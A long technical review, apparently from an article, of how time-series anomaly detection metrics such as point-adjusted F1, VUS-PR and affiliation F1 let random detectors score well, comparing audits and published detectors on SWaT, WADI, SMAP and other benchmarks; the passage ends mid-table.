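AutoVUS still gives uniform noise an average of 0.04 on TSB-AD at the 128-step maximum, where ordinary VUS-PR gives it 0.16. The 0.04 remains because AutoVUS chooses buffers using the detector's scores. Random scores are sometimes high just outside an event, and AutoVUS can pick the buffer that includes them. This resembles a best-threshold search, but the effect is small.

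The adjustment lowers real detectors' scores in proportion to how much they depend on the buffer. On one Yahoo series, the pretrained model Chronos responds sharply to the anomalies, and its score falls only from 0.99 under VUS-PR to 0.92 under AutoVUS. A nearest-neighbour detector with broad responses falls from 0.54 to 0.25. In an artificial test, a detector that fires only outside the edges of each event scores 0.64 under VUS-PR and 0.34 under AutoVUS. AutoVUS still gives some credit for near misses, so a detector can score above 0 without ever firing during an event.

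### The Numenta score

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark has its own scoring rule, based on the equal-length windows that together cover 10% of its data. Only the first alarm in a window earns a reward, which follows a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve and is larger for earlier alarms. Missed windows and false alarms lower the score. The weights come from three profiles: a standard one, one with a heavier penalty for false alarms, and one with a heavier penalty for missed events.

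The wide windows are easy for random alarms to hit, but each false alarm is penalized. A random alarm has a 10% chance of landing in a window, so there are on average nine false alarms for every hit. A few random alarms will therefore score better than no alarms only if the gain from detecting a new window is more than nine times the penalty for a false alarm. Each extra alarm helps less than the last, since second hits in a window add nothing to the score. An always-on alarm detects every window immediately but is penalized for every normal step outside the windows, so it should score very badly. The chance level depends on the profile, and a stricter penalty for false alarms lowers it.

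Published criticism mostly concerns other problems. Tatbul and colleagues summarise an analysis by Singh and Olinsky (2017), who object that evaluators must fix the window size in advance and that the scoring function is ambiguous in parts and contains unexplained constants. They also point out that the score has no lower bound. Readers therefore can't interpret it on the usual scale from 0 to 1, and negative scores occur in practice.

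Tatbul and colleagues also found that the Numenta score can reward early alarms only weakly. They built two sets of artificial alarms, one covering the early part of each event and the other the late part. The early set scored 0.67 and the late set 0.63 on the Numenta score, compared with 0.42 and 0.11 on range-based F1 with extra weight on early steps. On the taxi data, the Numenta score strongly favoured a detector that missed one of the three events completely.

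### Two newer proposals

PATE (Ghorbani, Reinders and Tax, 2024) weights each time step by how close it is to an event. *DQE* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other measures on artificial alarms. A detector that fired near an event without overlapping it scored 0.39 on PATE, and the score fell to 0.12 as the alarm moved away. Random alarms near events would presumably get partial credit too, so noise should score somewhat higher than it would without the proximity weights. But Li and colleagues don't list PATE among the measures they say overrate random alarms, which are affiliation F1, VUS-ROC and the ordinary ROC area.

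Their own measure, detection quality evaluation (DQE), also gives each event a zone. It divides the zone into the event itself, a near-miss area on either side, and the remainder, where every alarm is false. Each part gets a score between 0 and 1:

- Capture is 1 if any alarm falls inside the event.
- The near-miss score falls as alarms in the near-miss area get farther from the event or take up more time.
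- The false-alarm score falls as false alarms take up more time or become more scattered.

The score for an event is

√((capture + near-miss) / 2 × false-alarm score)

DQE averages this over all thresholds and then over all events. An always-on alarm scores 0 because its false alarms fill the whole remainder, which reduces the false-alarm score to 0.

For random alarms, DQE depends on how the scores are distributed. In the running example, with a near-miss area of 50 steps on each side of an event, suppose a detector gives each step a uniform random score. Most thresholds then flag so many steps that DQE is low, and it averages about 0.13. If the detector instead gives a random 2% of steps a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, every threshold between 0 and 1 produces detector A's alarms, and DQE is about 0.53.

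The false-alarm score penalizes sparse noise too little. In the example, a zone has about 36 of A's false alarms, but they fill only 2% of the remainder. The penalty for scattering grows with the logarithm of the number of flagged steps, so the score is still about 0.5 with 36 scattered alarms. A also captures 87% of the events and usually has one or two alarms in the near-miss area.

If C also gives its alarms a score of 1 and everything else 0, its DQE is 0.71 when its 20 false alarms form one run in the zone of an event it finds. If four fall in each zone instead, all far from the events, its DQE drops to 0.51, slightly below A's. DQE sets the near-miss score to 0 when a detector captures an event and raises false alarms but has no alarms in the near-miss area. This rule applies to C in all four zones where it finds the event, but it doesn't apply to A in most zones because some of A's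 random alarms fall near the event.

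## What happens when random detectors are run through every metric?

Two audits each ran one set of no-skill detectors through a dozen or more metrics. In both, the area under the precision-recall curve resisted score inflation well, but the results differ on how easily several other metrics can be inflated. Most of the difference comes from how each audit generated its noise and how many tries it allowed.

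### Average scores of real and random detectors

Yang and colleagues released their audit in November 2025, and the later revision covers 23 metrics and four real detectors: an autoregressive model, the density-based method LOF, and two neural networks, TimesNet and an autoencoder. They ran the detectors on artificial series of 5,000 to 50,000 steps with anomaly prevalence from 5% to 20%, and on a few real series from NAB, Yahoo and AIOPS, a collection of web-service measurements.

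The experiment used three kinds of random predictor. One gives every step a uniform random score and flags the steps with the highest scores, one raises alarms in random bursts, and one flags each step independently with a fixed probability. All three have an alarm rate based on the true share of anomalous steps. Each ran 20 times per series.

| Metric | Mean, real detectors | Mean, random predictors | Random as a share of real |
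|---|---|---|---|
| PA-F1 | 0.842 | 0.433 | 51% |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.840 | 0.593 | 71% |
| Numenta score, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.297 | 0.293 | 99% |
| Precision-recall area | 0.714 | 0.057 | 8% |

The Numenta score does worst. Yang and colleagues also measured how many standard deviations each real detector scored above the noise, and for the Numenta score the average was negative for all four detectors. The only other metric with this problem was temporal distance, which adds up the gaps between alarms and anomalies. The Numenta score has no lower bound, so rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1 can push most values close together. That might explain part of the near-tie, but rescaling can't make a detector that beat the noise score below it.

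The audit summarises each metric with an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the mean scores of real and random detectors divided by the typical standard deviation of the two groups. A large d means that the two groups of scores rarely overlap, but the gap between them can still be small. In the first version of the audit, PA-F1 averaged 0.702 for real detectors and 0.664 for noise, a gap of only 0.038, yet its d was 3.98, where statisticians usually call anything above 0.8 large. Random scores on a long series hardly vary from run to run, so dividing by their spread can turn a tiny gap into a large d.

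The first version also reports that real detectors outscored random ones 78% of the time under PA-F1. Two bell curves 3.98 standard deviations apart would give 99.8%. The 78% and the 3.98 are both averages over many series, so point adjustment probably separated real detectors from random ones cleanly on some series and not on others.

Their third statistic, monotonicity, tests whether a metric follows gradual changes in quality. They took good predictions, degraded them in steps until only noise was left, and computed the rank correlation between the quality level and the score. A value of 1 means the score fell at every step. The Numenta score had a correlation of 0.049 in the first version, so it barely followed the decline in quality.

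The PA-F1 figure for noise, 0.433, is much lower than the 0.93 to 0.97 that Kim and colleagues measured on four benchmarks. The alarm rate explains a large part of this. If random alarms are as common as anomalous steps, PA-F1 is

2R / (R + 2 − γ)

where R is recall after adjustment. Even if the alarms hit every segment, this is only 0.68 at 5% prevalence and 0.71 at 20%. The first version's 0.664 is close to that limit.

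The further drop to 0.433 in the revised version may come from the real series. Noise has a precision-recall area about equal to the prevalence, so its mean of 0.057 suggests an average prevalence of about 6%, near the bottom of the range for the artificial series. Real series with rare anomalies must therefore weigh heavily in the averages. Yahoo's anomalies last about two steps, and random alarms seldom hit segments that short.

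### One attempt or the best of 41

Lyu asks the tougher question of whether noise can match the best real detector on the same series. The July 2026 audit covers twelve metrics, with PA-F1 as a control. The main data are the 250 series of the UCR archive, each with a single anomaly.

Each series gets 41 noise attempts: ten white-noise scores, ten random walks, ten single spikes at random places, ten regular spike trains and one constant score. The real detectors are six standard methods: Matrix Profile (which looks for stretches unlike any other in the series), Isolation Forest, LOF, principal component analysis, nearest-neighbour distance and an autoregressive model. For metrics that need a threshold, both real detectors and noise are scored at the best of 15 thresholds.

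A metric fails on a series if noise reaches at least 90% of the best score from a real detector. Lyu takes the best result from N attempts and varies N. Reporting the best of N runs is a common bad practice in machine learning, where researchers may train a network with several random seeds and publish only the best result.

| Metric | Fails with one attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
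| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| ROC area | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50% | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Precision-recall area | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With a single attempt, PA-F1 fails on roughly a quarter of the series or more, while each replacement for point adjustment fails on at most about a tenth. But with 41 attempts, affiliation F1 fails on 98% of the series and PA-F1 on 76%.

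A simple calculation reproduces the affiliation results. If a detector raises one alarm at a random place in a series with one short anomaly, its affiliation precision is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Recall is nearly equal to precision, so F1 exceeds 0.9 in about one attempt in ten. If attempts are independent, the best of three exceeds 0.9 on 27% of series, the best of ten on 65% and the best of 41 on 99%. Lyu found that the share of series passed 25% at three attempts, and the calculated shares for ten and 41 attempts are within five percentage points of the measured ones.

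The same calculation greatly overestimates the success rate of noise on VUS-PR. If every attempt had a 2% chance on every series, the best of 41 would succeed on 56% of them, but the measured figure is 8%. The successes must be concentrated on a small group of series where noise wins easily. Lyu reports that the best real detectors also do very badly on those series, with median scores between 0.04 and 0.17 depending on the metric, so noise can reach 90% of their scores while scoring very low itself. The 8% is therefore mostly a sign of weak detectors, and VUS-PR may be safer than it looks.

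In another experiment, Lyu tested how far off a detector can be and still score well, by shifting the true labels by multiples of the median anomaly length and scoring them as a detector's output. Under affiliation F1, the shifted labels still earned at least 90% of the best real detector's score at four anomaly lengths, the largest shift tested. They stayed above that level up to two lengths under ROC measures and up to half a length under the remaining metrics. Affiliation F1 scores distances relative to the whole zone, which on the UCR archive is the entire series. An alarm 400 steps from an anomaly in a 30,000-step series is closer than about 97% of random points.

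### Why ROC areas inflate

Lyu attributes the difference between ROC and precision-recall areas to their spread. A random detector's ROC area is centred on 0.5 but varies widely, because a series with one anomaly has in effect a single positive sample. Enough attempts will produce a high value. A random detector's precision-recall area stays near the prevalence, so repeated attempts do little to raise the best score.

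For white noise, the first part is wrong. If every step gets an independent score, the standard deviation of the ROC area is about

1 / √(12m)

where m is the number of anomalous steps, assuming normal steps are much more numerous. With 100 anomalous steps it is 0.03. An area of 0.9 would be 14 standard deviations above the mean, which neither 41 attempts nor 41 million would produce.

A random walk over 30,000 steps, by contrast, changes little within a 100-step anomaly compared with its range over the whole series. All 100 steps have nearly the same score, so the segment acts like one sample, and the ROC area is the share of normal steps on which the walk is lower. If that share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a walk has a 10% chance of exceeding 0.9, and the best of ten walks exceeds 0.9 on 65% of series, compared with the 60% that Lyu measured.

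The share isn't exactly uniform for a random walk. Its chance of exceeding 0.9 is about 7% for an anomaly in the middle of the series and 20% for one at the end. At least one of ten walks would then succeed on 50% to 90% of series, depending on where the anomalies are, and the measured value falls inside this range.

The other kinds of noise contribute almost nothing to the ROC results. White noise gives areas under the curve that vary too little, and a constant score or a few spikes leave nearly all steps tied, which gives an area of about 0.5. So only 10 of the 41 attempts have a real chance of succeeding. Under the uniform assumption, one attempt drawn from all 41 would succeed on about 2% of series and the best of ten on about 22%, close to the measured 4% and 25%.

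N is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of noise. ROC area fails on a quarter of the series after 11 attempts from the mixed pool, but three random walks should be enough. Many real detectors also produce smooth scores because they compute each score from a sliding window. The scores of a poor detector retrained with different seeds could therefore vary more like random walks than like white noise.

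The prevalence is only the average precision-recall area for noise, not a ceiling. A random walk that happens to peak at the anomaly can score close to 1, but a high precision-recall area takes much more luck than a high ROC area. The best real detectors have a median precision-recall area of 0.51 on the UCR archive, so noise has to reach about 0.46. At a prevalence of 0.34%, the walk must then be higher during the anomaly than on about 99.6% of normal steps, compared with 90% for an ROC area of 0.9.

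### Where the pattern breaks

Lyu repeated the test on five other benchmarks. With one attempt, no replacement metric failed on more than about 12% of the series in any benchmark. PSM has only one series, which is too few to calculate a failure rate. For the others, the table gives the results for the best of 41 attempts.

| Metric | UCR | SMAP | MSL | SMD | NAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 98% | 85% | 77% | 7% | 60% |
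| VUS-ROC | 60% | 42% | 41% | 0% | 62% |
| VUS-PR | 8% | 5% | 9% | 4% | 25% |
| PA%K, K = 20% | 7% | 10% | 14% | 7% | 29% |
| Range-based F1 | 6% | 15% | 23% | 0% | 35% |

Noise almost never succeeds on SMD. Lyu attributes this to the real detectors, which score higher there than on the other benchmarks and are therefore harder to beat. That can't be the whole reason, because the best real detectors already scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the UCR series where noise succeeded under affiliation F1 and the ROC measures. The number of events is probably more important. An SMD series has about 12 events on average, while SMAP and MSL series mostly have one. To score well on 12 events, a random walk has to be high during all of them, and affiliation F1 averages the effect of chance matches over 12 zones.

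On NAB, even the metrics that resist noise elsewhere fail on a quarter or more of the series, probably because NAB's wide label windows consist largely of normal steps. These windows give a random walk many more labelled steps to hit by chance, while a real detector that flags only the abnormal part gets a low precision-recall score. High prevalence alone doesn't seem to explain the failures, since MSL's median prevalence is 6.6% and VUS-PR fails on only 9% of its series. But the samples are small. MSL has 22 series in this test, so 9% is two series.

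One precision-recall measure, Range-AUC-PR, also fails on the UCR archive, on 52% of series at 41 attempts. It uses a single buffer length, whereas VUS-PR averages over many. Lyu dismisses the failures as an artefact of real detectors scoring too low, noting that none reaches 0.6 on those series.

The failures may have a more specific cause. The most effective noise against this measure is a constant score, equivalent to an alarm that is always on. It produces a single point on the precision-recall curve, with full recall and precision equal to the prevalence, γ. Software often starts the curve at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0. A straight line between these two points has an area of about (1 + γ)/2, or 0.50 at UCR prevalence, which is close to the median of 0.51 for the best noise. Noise that always scores about 0.51 succeeds whenever the best real detector scores below 0.57, which would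 explain why the failures stop just below 0.6. If so, the failures result from how the software draws the curve rather than from chance.

### Why the audits disagree

Random detectors score much higher on PA-F1 in Lyu's audit than in the audit by Yang and colleagues. Anomalies are rarer in the UCR archive, which Lyu uses, than in Yang and colleagues' artificial series. That should lower the scores, but the audits' different threshold rules have a larger effect. Lyu picks a good threshold for each run, while Yang and colleagues fix the alarm rate near the true prevalence, which is far too high for random alarms to do well under point adjustment.

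The threshold matters less for affiliation F1. When Lyu also had each detector flag exactly as many steps as there are anomalous ones, affiliation F1 still failed on 66% of series, while plain F1 and range-based F1 failed on 9% and 8%. White noise can't produce this result, because about 100 scattered alarms reliably score near 0.67. The highest values of a random walk fall close together and act like one or two alarms. If each of ten walks had a 10% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed on 65% of series.

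Whether ROC area appears robust to random scores depends on the type of noise tested. Yang and colleagues list area measures and VUS as robust, without separating the ROC and precision-recall versions. Their noise includes short bursts but no random walks, and they average over runs, whereas Lyu takes the best run. The two audits agree on averages. In Lyu's test, a typical single random attempt has an ROC area of 0.50, compared with 0.99 for the best real detector. A researcher who runs a detector once can therefore rely on Yang and colleagues' more favourable finding, but readers can't apply it to a published ROC area if they don't know how many runs preceded it.

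The reference detectors also differ. Yang and colleagues average over four, while Lyu takes the best of six on each series, which favours the real detectors and makes the single-attempt results look more reassuring. The best real affiliation F1 has a median of 1.00 on the UCR archive, so noise needs about 0.90 to reach 90% of that. Against Yang and colleagues' mean of 0.84, it would need only 0.76, and Lyu's white noise has a median of 0.75. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but a single random run could apparently come close to an average real detector.

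Neither audit establishes how well VUS-PR resists random detectors when its buffers are long. Lyu's typical random attempt gets a VUS-PR of about 0.01 on UCR, but noise scored far higher with the long buffers that Sylligardos and colleagues tried on TSB-AD, so the low UCR score doesn't generalize to other settings.

Each audit has further gaps. Yang and colleagues rely heavily on artificial anomalies, and their random predictors require the true prevalence as an input. They also tested an attacker that uses the labels to search for alarms that maximise each metric. It scored close to real detectors on several metrics, but this test measures resistance to cheating rather than how a metric scores a blind detector, which has no access to the labels. Lyu used no neural networks and did not include SWaT or WADI, the water-system benchmarks on which random scores did so well under point adjustment.

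Lyu also questions the other audit's independence, saying that its lead author, Kaixiang Yang, co-authored *SimAD*, which proposes rival versions of affiliation F1. These appear to be two people with the same name. The audit's Kaixiang Yang is a master's student at Yunnan University, while the *SimAD* co-author works at South China University of Technology. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, a later survey from the *SimAD* group (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), lists the same affiliation for the co-author. The audit's advice on choosing metrics also doesn't include the *SimAD* versions.

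### Proving how a metric behaves

An experiment can miss the kind of noise that breaks a metric, as the random walks show. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (October 2025) instead defines nine properties that a good metric should have and uses proofs to check 37 metrics against them. Each property specifies which of two sets of alarms that differ in one respect should score higher, assuming that the labels are correct and every alarm has a downside.

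| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Finding an event that was missed before raises the score |
| 2. Redundant alarms | A further separate alarm in an event already found lowers it |
| 3. False positives | Making a false alarm longer lowers it |
| 4. False alarms | More separate false alarms lower it |
| 5. Position | Moving false alarms within a normal stretch changes nothing |
| 6. Trust | One new false alarm costs more than better coverage of a found event can earn |
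| 7. Coverage | Flagging more of an event, without extra alarms, raises it |
| 8. Timing | An earlier first alarm raises it |
| 9. Early bias | Moving a flagged step earlier within an event raises it |

No existing metric has all nine properties. Plain F1 has properties 1, 5 and 7, PA-F1 has 1, 5 and 6, and affiliation F1 has none. A single counterexample is enough to show that a metric lacks a property. For instance, plain F1 lacks property 3 because it stays at 0 when a detector that has found no anomalies adds another false positive.

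The number of properties a metric satisfies is a poor guide to how much it inflates scores. PA-F1 satisfies as many as plain F1, though random alarms can score above 0.9 under PA-F1 and near 0.1 under plain F1. Balanced point adjustment satisfies none, yet it keeps random alarms at the score of an always-on detector when its width suits the segments. PA-F1 even satisfies property 6 because of the adjustment that inflates its scores. Better coverage of a detected event can't outweigh a false alarm, since coverage adds nothing to the score after adjustment. The properties concern which of two alarm patterns should score higher, and none of them sets the score a blind detector should get. The study also leaves out metrics computed from raw anomaly scores, so it can't test the difference between ROC and precision-recall areas.

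The paper then constructs two metrics. LARM has all nine properties:

LARM = average event credit − 2 × false alarms − length penalty

A detected event scores (1 + α)/2^k, where k is the number of separate alarms inside it and α, between 0 and 1, rises with early coverage; an undetected event scores 0. Each normal stretch adds a length penalty between 0 and 1, which grows with the number of false steps in it. A detector that raises no alarms scores 0.

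Random alarms score very poorly under LARM. In the running example, detector A has about 186 separate false alarms and scores around −380. The always-on detector B scores about −17, because its continuous alarm counts only once in each of the six normal stretches. Average event credit can't exceed 1 and each false alarm subtracts 2, so any detector with even one false alarm scores below one that never raises an alarm. Staying silent is the best no-skill strategy under LARM, and it beats even detector C, which finds four of the five events but scores between about −2.6 and −2.1 if its 20 false steps form one run.

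The second metric, ALARM, is more lenient. It gives a full point for each detected event and subtracts half a point for each false alarm by default, so one detection offsets two false alarms. It subtracts more for an alarm that starts before an event and runs into it, and less for one that continues after the event ends. It has its own set of nine properties, adapted to these distinctions.

| Detector | ALARM score |
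|---|---|
| C, false steps in one run | about 3.1 to 3.6 |
| Silent | 0 |
| B (always on) | about −4 |
| C, false steps scattered | about −6.5 to −6.0 |
| A (random, 2% of steps) | about −90 |

ALARM ranks C first when C's false steps form a single run. If they are scattered, C has 20 false alarms instead of one and scores below both a detector that never fires and one that always fires. Raising the tolerance from two false alarms per detection to ten would raise C's score to between about 1.6 and 2.1, above both no-skill detectors.

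## How far did inflated scores mislead published comparisons?

Under point adjustment, random scores beat seven published detectors on four of five benchmarks. Several of those detectors still score well above chance on plain F1, so they aren't necessarily useless. To see how much of the reported progress is real, an evaluator has to remove the adjustment and compare the detectors with very simple methods that, unlike random scores, use the signal.

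### Two baselines that need no training

Kim and colleagues tested two such methods. The raw-input baseline scores each 120-step window of data from all sensors by its Euclidean norm, a measure of how large the values are. The untrained-network baseline feeds the same window through a small recurrent network with random weights and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The two baselines behave alike because this error roughly tracks the size of the input.

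| Dataset | Random scores | Raw input | Untrained network | Best published detector | Published detectors above both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.216 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.810 (GDN) | 2 of 7 |
| WADI | 0.109 | 0.353 | 0.331 | 0.570 (GDN) | 1 of 7 |
| MSL | 0.190 | 0.239 | 0.236 | 0.217 (GDN) | 0 of 7 |
| SMAP | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.333 (DAGMM) | 5 of 7 |
| SMD | 0.080 | 0.494 | 0.466 | 0.529 (GDN) | 1 of 7 |

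All of these are plain F1 scores at the best threshold. Only nine of the 35 published results beat both baselines, and five of those nine are on SMAP, where the baselines are at chance level. Kim and colleagues write that GDN beats both baselines on every dataset, but in their table it does so on only four of the five and falls slightly short on MSL.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the trained detectors. Kim and colleagues tried windows of at most 100 steps for the detectors they reran, and found that longer windows tend to raise the raw-input score on SWaT, WADI and SMAP. But the SWaT result doesn't depend on a long window, since Sarfraz and colleagues got 0.782 using the size of the input at a single time step.

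Their precision and recall figures suggest why so many methods score about 0.78 on SWaT. The single-step baseline, a one-line formula, has a precision of 0.985 and a recall of 0.648. Three neural networks, DAGMM, OmniAnomaly and USAD, all have a precision of about 0.99 and a recall of about 0.63. One long attack accounts for about two-thirds of SWaT's anomalous steps, so these detectors may be detecting little besides that attack. On the 127-sensor version of WADI, the same four methods are even closer, with precision between 0.99 and 1 and recall of 0.16, so they are apparently flagging almost the same steps.

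### Did point adjustment change the rankings?

If point adjustment raised every detector's score by the same amount, the best detector would still rank first. To check whether adjustment changes comparisons, Kim and colleagues correlated adjusted and plain F1 across detectors. On SWaT, the Pearson correlation was −0.59 and the Kendall correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.07. On WADI, they were 0.41 and 0.43.

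These correlations overstate how much point adjustment changed the rankings. Each is based on only eight detectors, including the random one, which has a very high adjusted score and a very low plain score. Without the random detector, the Pearson correlation rises to about 0.23 on SWaT and 0.95 on WADI. Among detectors that use the signal, point adjustment barely changed the order on WADI. On SWaT, most plain scores are too close together to give a meaningful order.

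Point adjustment distorts the rankings more on the other datasets. On SMAP, DAGMM and GDN have the two highest plain F1 scores of the seven published detectors but the two lowest PA-F1 scores. MSCRED ranks first after adjustment with a PA-F1 of 0.942, but its plain F1 of 0.232 is barely above that of an always-on alarm. On SMD, GDN has the best plain F1 but ranks fifth after adjustment.

Sarfraz and colleagues found an even clearer case on SWaT. MERLIN, which searches for stretches of a series that are unlike any other, has a PA-F1 of 0.934, the second highest of the seven published methods they tested. Its plain F1 is 0.217, which it reaches by flagging every step, and its precision-recall area of 0.116 is slightly below the prevalence. Point adjustment therefore hides MERLIN's lack of skill on SWaT, although the method does well on four UCR series, where its plain F1 is between 0.80 and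 0.99.

### The Anomaly Transformer

The published results for Anomaly Transformer relied on point adjustment. Gim and Min scored the detector with and without it:

| Dataset | Plain F1 | PA-F1 | PA%K, K = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.191 | 0.943 | 0.190 |
| SMAP | 0.227 | 0.882 | 0.410 |
| SWaT | 0.217 | 0.917 | 0.217 |

The plain scores match those of an always-on alarm, so the search found no threshold that worked better than flagging everything. The PA-F1 scores are in the range that random alarms reach with a good threshold. Requiring alarms on more than 20% of a segment removes the gain on MSL and SWaT, which would fit a detector that raises a few scattered alarms.

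Gim and Min's threshold search missed the best threshold in several other cases, so the result here may also understate the detector's skill. But Anomaly Transformer also did poorly on measures that need no threshold. In the TSB-AD benchmark, Liu and Paparrizos measured its average ROC area as 0.50 on univariate series and 0.52 on multivariate ones, where chance is 0.5. It ranked last by VUS-PR in both halves of the benchmark.

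Sarfraz and colleagues got a very different result for Anomaly Transformer on SWaT, a plain F1 of 0.765. Their test set had a tenth as many steps, and they reported the better of each method's results with and without rescaled errors. The model's precision of 0.943 and recall of 0.643 are close to those of the raw-input baseline, so its scores may have mostly followed the size of the input in their setup. Even if their F1 is right, Anomaly Transformer does slightly worse than a formula with no training, while its PA-F1 of 0.941 is the highest of any published method in their SWaT comparison.

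### Easy data is a separate problem

A detector can also score well because almost any method works on the dataset. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argue that most of the series in popular benchmarks from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA have at least one of four flaws: the anomalies are trivial to find, unrealistically common, wrongly labelled, or concentrated near the end of the series. They showed that a single line of code can solve some of the datasets. *Serious issues with Time Series Anomaly Detection Research*, a blog post about a talk on this work, gives a rough, second-hand estimate that perhaps 90% of benchmark datasets could be solved with one line of code or a decades-old method.

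One-line detectors use the signal, so their high scores aren't evidence against a metric. If an anomaly is a huge spike, a detector that finds it deserves a high score under any sensible measure. Comparing these detectors with random scores helps separate easy data from a flawed metric. On SWaT, the raw-input baseline gets a plain F1 of 0.781 and random scores get 0.216, so the baseline's high score comes from easy data. After adjustment, random scores get 0.969, which is higher than the baseline's 0.873, so the metric is also flawed.

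When anomalies tend to fall near the end of a series, their position is predictable. A detector that ignores the signal and always flags the last few steps could then do well under any metric, so replacing the metric wouldn't help.

Liu and Paparrizos argue that trivial datasets don't always need to be removed, because it is useful to know when a sophisticated detector fails on an easy anomaly. They also object to Wu and Keogh's replacement, the UCR archive, because each series has exactly one labelled anomaly, often artificial, and other suspicious stretches are left unlabelled.

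Multivariate benchmarks may also be easier than they look. Liu and Paparrizos found that in some of them only a few channels, often just one, help detect anomalies. *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) makes the broader claim in its title. A detector built to model relationships between sensors can't show its advantage on such data.

### Simple detectors against deep ones

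Sarfraz and colleagues tested whether complex detectors beat simple ones without the adjustment. Their strongest simple method uses principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the main directions, typically 30, in which the sensors vary together during normal operation, then scores each test step by how poorly those directions reproduce it. GDN was the best of the published methods on plain F1.

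| Dataset | Plain F1, GDN | Plain F1, PCA | PA-F1, GDN | PA-F1, PCA | PA-F1, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.866 | 0.895 | 0.963 |
| WADI, 127 sensors | 0.347 | 0.501 | 0.767 | 0.621 | 0.783 |
| WADI, 112 sensors | 0.571 | 0.655 | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.907 |
| SMD | 0.526 | 0.572 | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.894 |

PCA wins on all four datasets under plain F1, but GDN wins on three of them under PA-F1. A researcher who used only adjusted scores would have concluded that the graph neural network was worth its extra complexity. Both columns come from the same experiment, so this is the most direct evidence here that point adjustment misled a comparison between real detectors.

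PCA's lead on SWaT is fragile, though. Its plain F1 ranges from 0.756 to 0.833 depending on how the evaluator rescales the errors, and it leads GDN by only 0.023. Garg and colleagues likewise found that how a detector converts errors into anomaly scores often matters more than the underlying model. PCA's precision-recall area on SWaT is also slightly lower than GDN's, at 0.744 against 0.762. On WADI, PCA's lead is larger and holds for precision-recall area too.

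Their comparison on MSL and SMAP is weaker. Sarfraz and colleagues averaged their own baselines over the individual series, but took the published detectors' scores from Kim and colleagues, whose random scores match the chance level for each dataset as a whole. Using the size of the input at a single step as the anomaly score gets 0.395 on MSL in Sarfraz and colleagues' table, while Kim and colleagues measured 0.239 for a very similar raw-input baseline. The difference in averaging could therefore explain much of PCA's apparent lead on these two datasets.

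To test what the neural networks had learned, they also fitted a linear model to imitate each trained network's outputs, then used the linear copy as a detector. GDN's plain F1 changed from 0.810 to 0.808 on SWaT and from 0.571 to 0.543 on WADI. For TranAD, a transformer-based detector, it changed from 0.799 to 0.800 on SWaT and from 0.511 to 0.572 on WADI. Apparently, a linear model can also find the anomalies that these networks can find.

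This finding concerns these networks on these datasets, and it doesn't depend on point adjustment. Nonlinear models might still help on data with subtler anomalies. Sehili and Zhang (2023) blamed both the algorithms and the evaluation in the title of a paper on multivariate series, "Fancy algorithms and flawed evaluation methodology".

### The same detectors under different measures

TSB-AD allows a broader comparison because Liu and Paparrizos scored every detector under nine measures on the same cleaned data. They ranked the detectors by VUS-PR, which Paparrizos helped develop. The table shows seven of the 32 detectors they ran on univariate series.

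| Detector | Type | VUS-PR | Plain F1 | PA-F1 | Event-based F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-PCA | PCA on sliding windows | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| KShapeAD | Clustering of shapes | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| CNN | Small neural network | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Spectral residual | Frequency analysis | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| TimesFM | Pretrained forecaster | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
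| Chronos | Pretrained forecaster | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Transformer | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Sub-PCA ranks first under VUS-PR, but 23 of the other 31 detectors beat it under PA-F1. Across all 32, the correlation between average PA-F1 and average VUS-PR is only about 0.04, so a detector's rank under one measure barely helps predict its rank under the other.

Inflation is probably only part of the explanation. Spectral residual also ranks first under event-based F1, which counts each anomaly segment only once. In one of Liu and Paparrizos's artificial examples, uniform random scores got 0.73 under PA-F1 but only 0.21 under event-based F1, so spectral residual's event-based score of 0.67 is hard to attribute to noise. Spectral residual seems good at raising short alarms during many events, whereas detectors score higher under VUS-PR if they respond throughout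 an anomaly. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what a detector should do.

Random scores also did less well on TSB-AD than on the older benchmarks. When Liu and Paparrizos added them to the 32 detectors, the random scores placed 26th under PA-F1. Anomalies in TSB-AD are rarer and shorter than in SWaT or SMAP, and random alarms gain less from the adjustment on such data. But PA-F1 still ranked random scores above seven working detectors, so it is a poor basis for choosing between detectors.

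Some neural networks are competitive under VUS-PR. Statistical methods make up more than half of the top 12 on univariate series, but on multivariate series a CNN, OmniAnomaly and a recurrent network called LSTMAD all average 0.31, the same as PCA. Liu and Paparrizos conclude that simple networks usually beat elaborate ones such as transformers. Performance can also depend heavily on the dataset, as OmniAnomaly did no better than random scores on SMAP in the comparison by Kim and colleagues.

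### A random control in 2026

*When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an autoencoder detects anomalies better if it also has a graph of which sensors influence which others. The experiment compared the full model with a plain autoencoder that has no graph, and it also included random scores.

| Detector | PA-F1, MSL | PA-F1, SMAP | PA-F1, PSM | Plain F1, MSL | ROC area, MSL |
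|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.874 | 0.842 | 0.981 | 0.199 | 0.502 |
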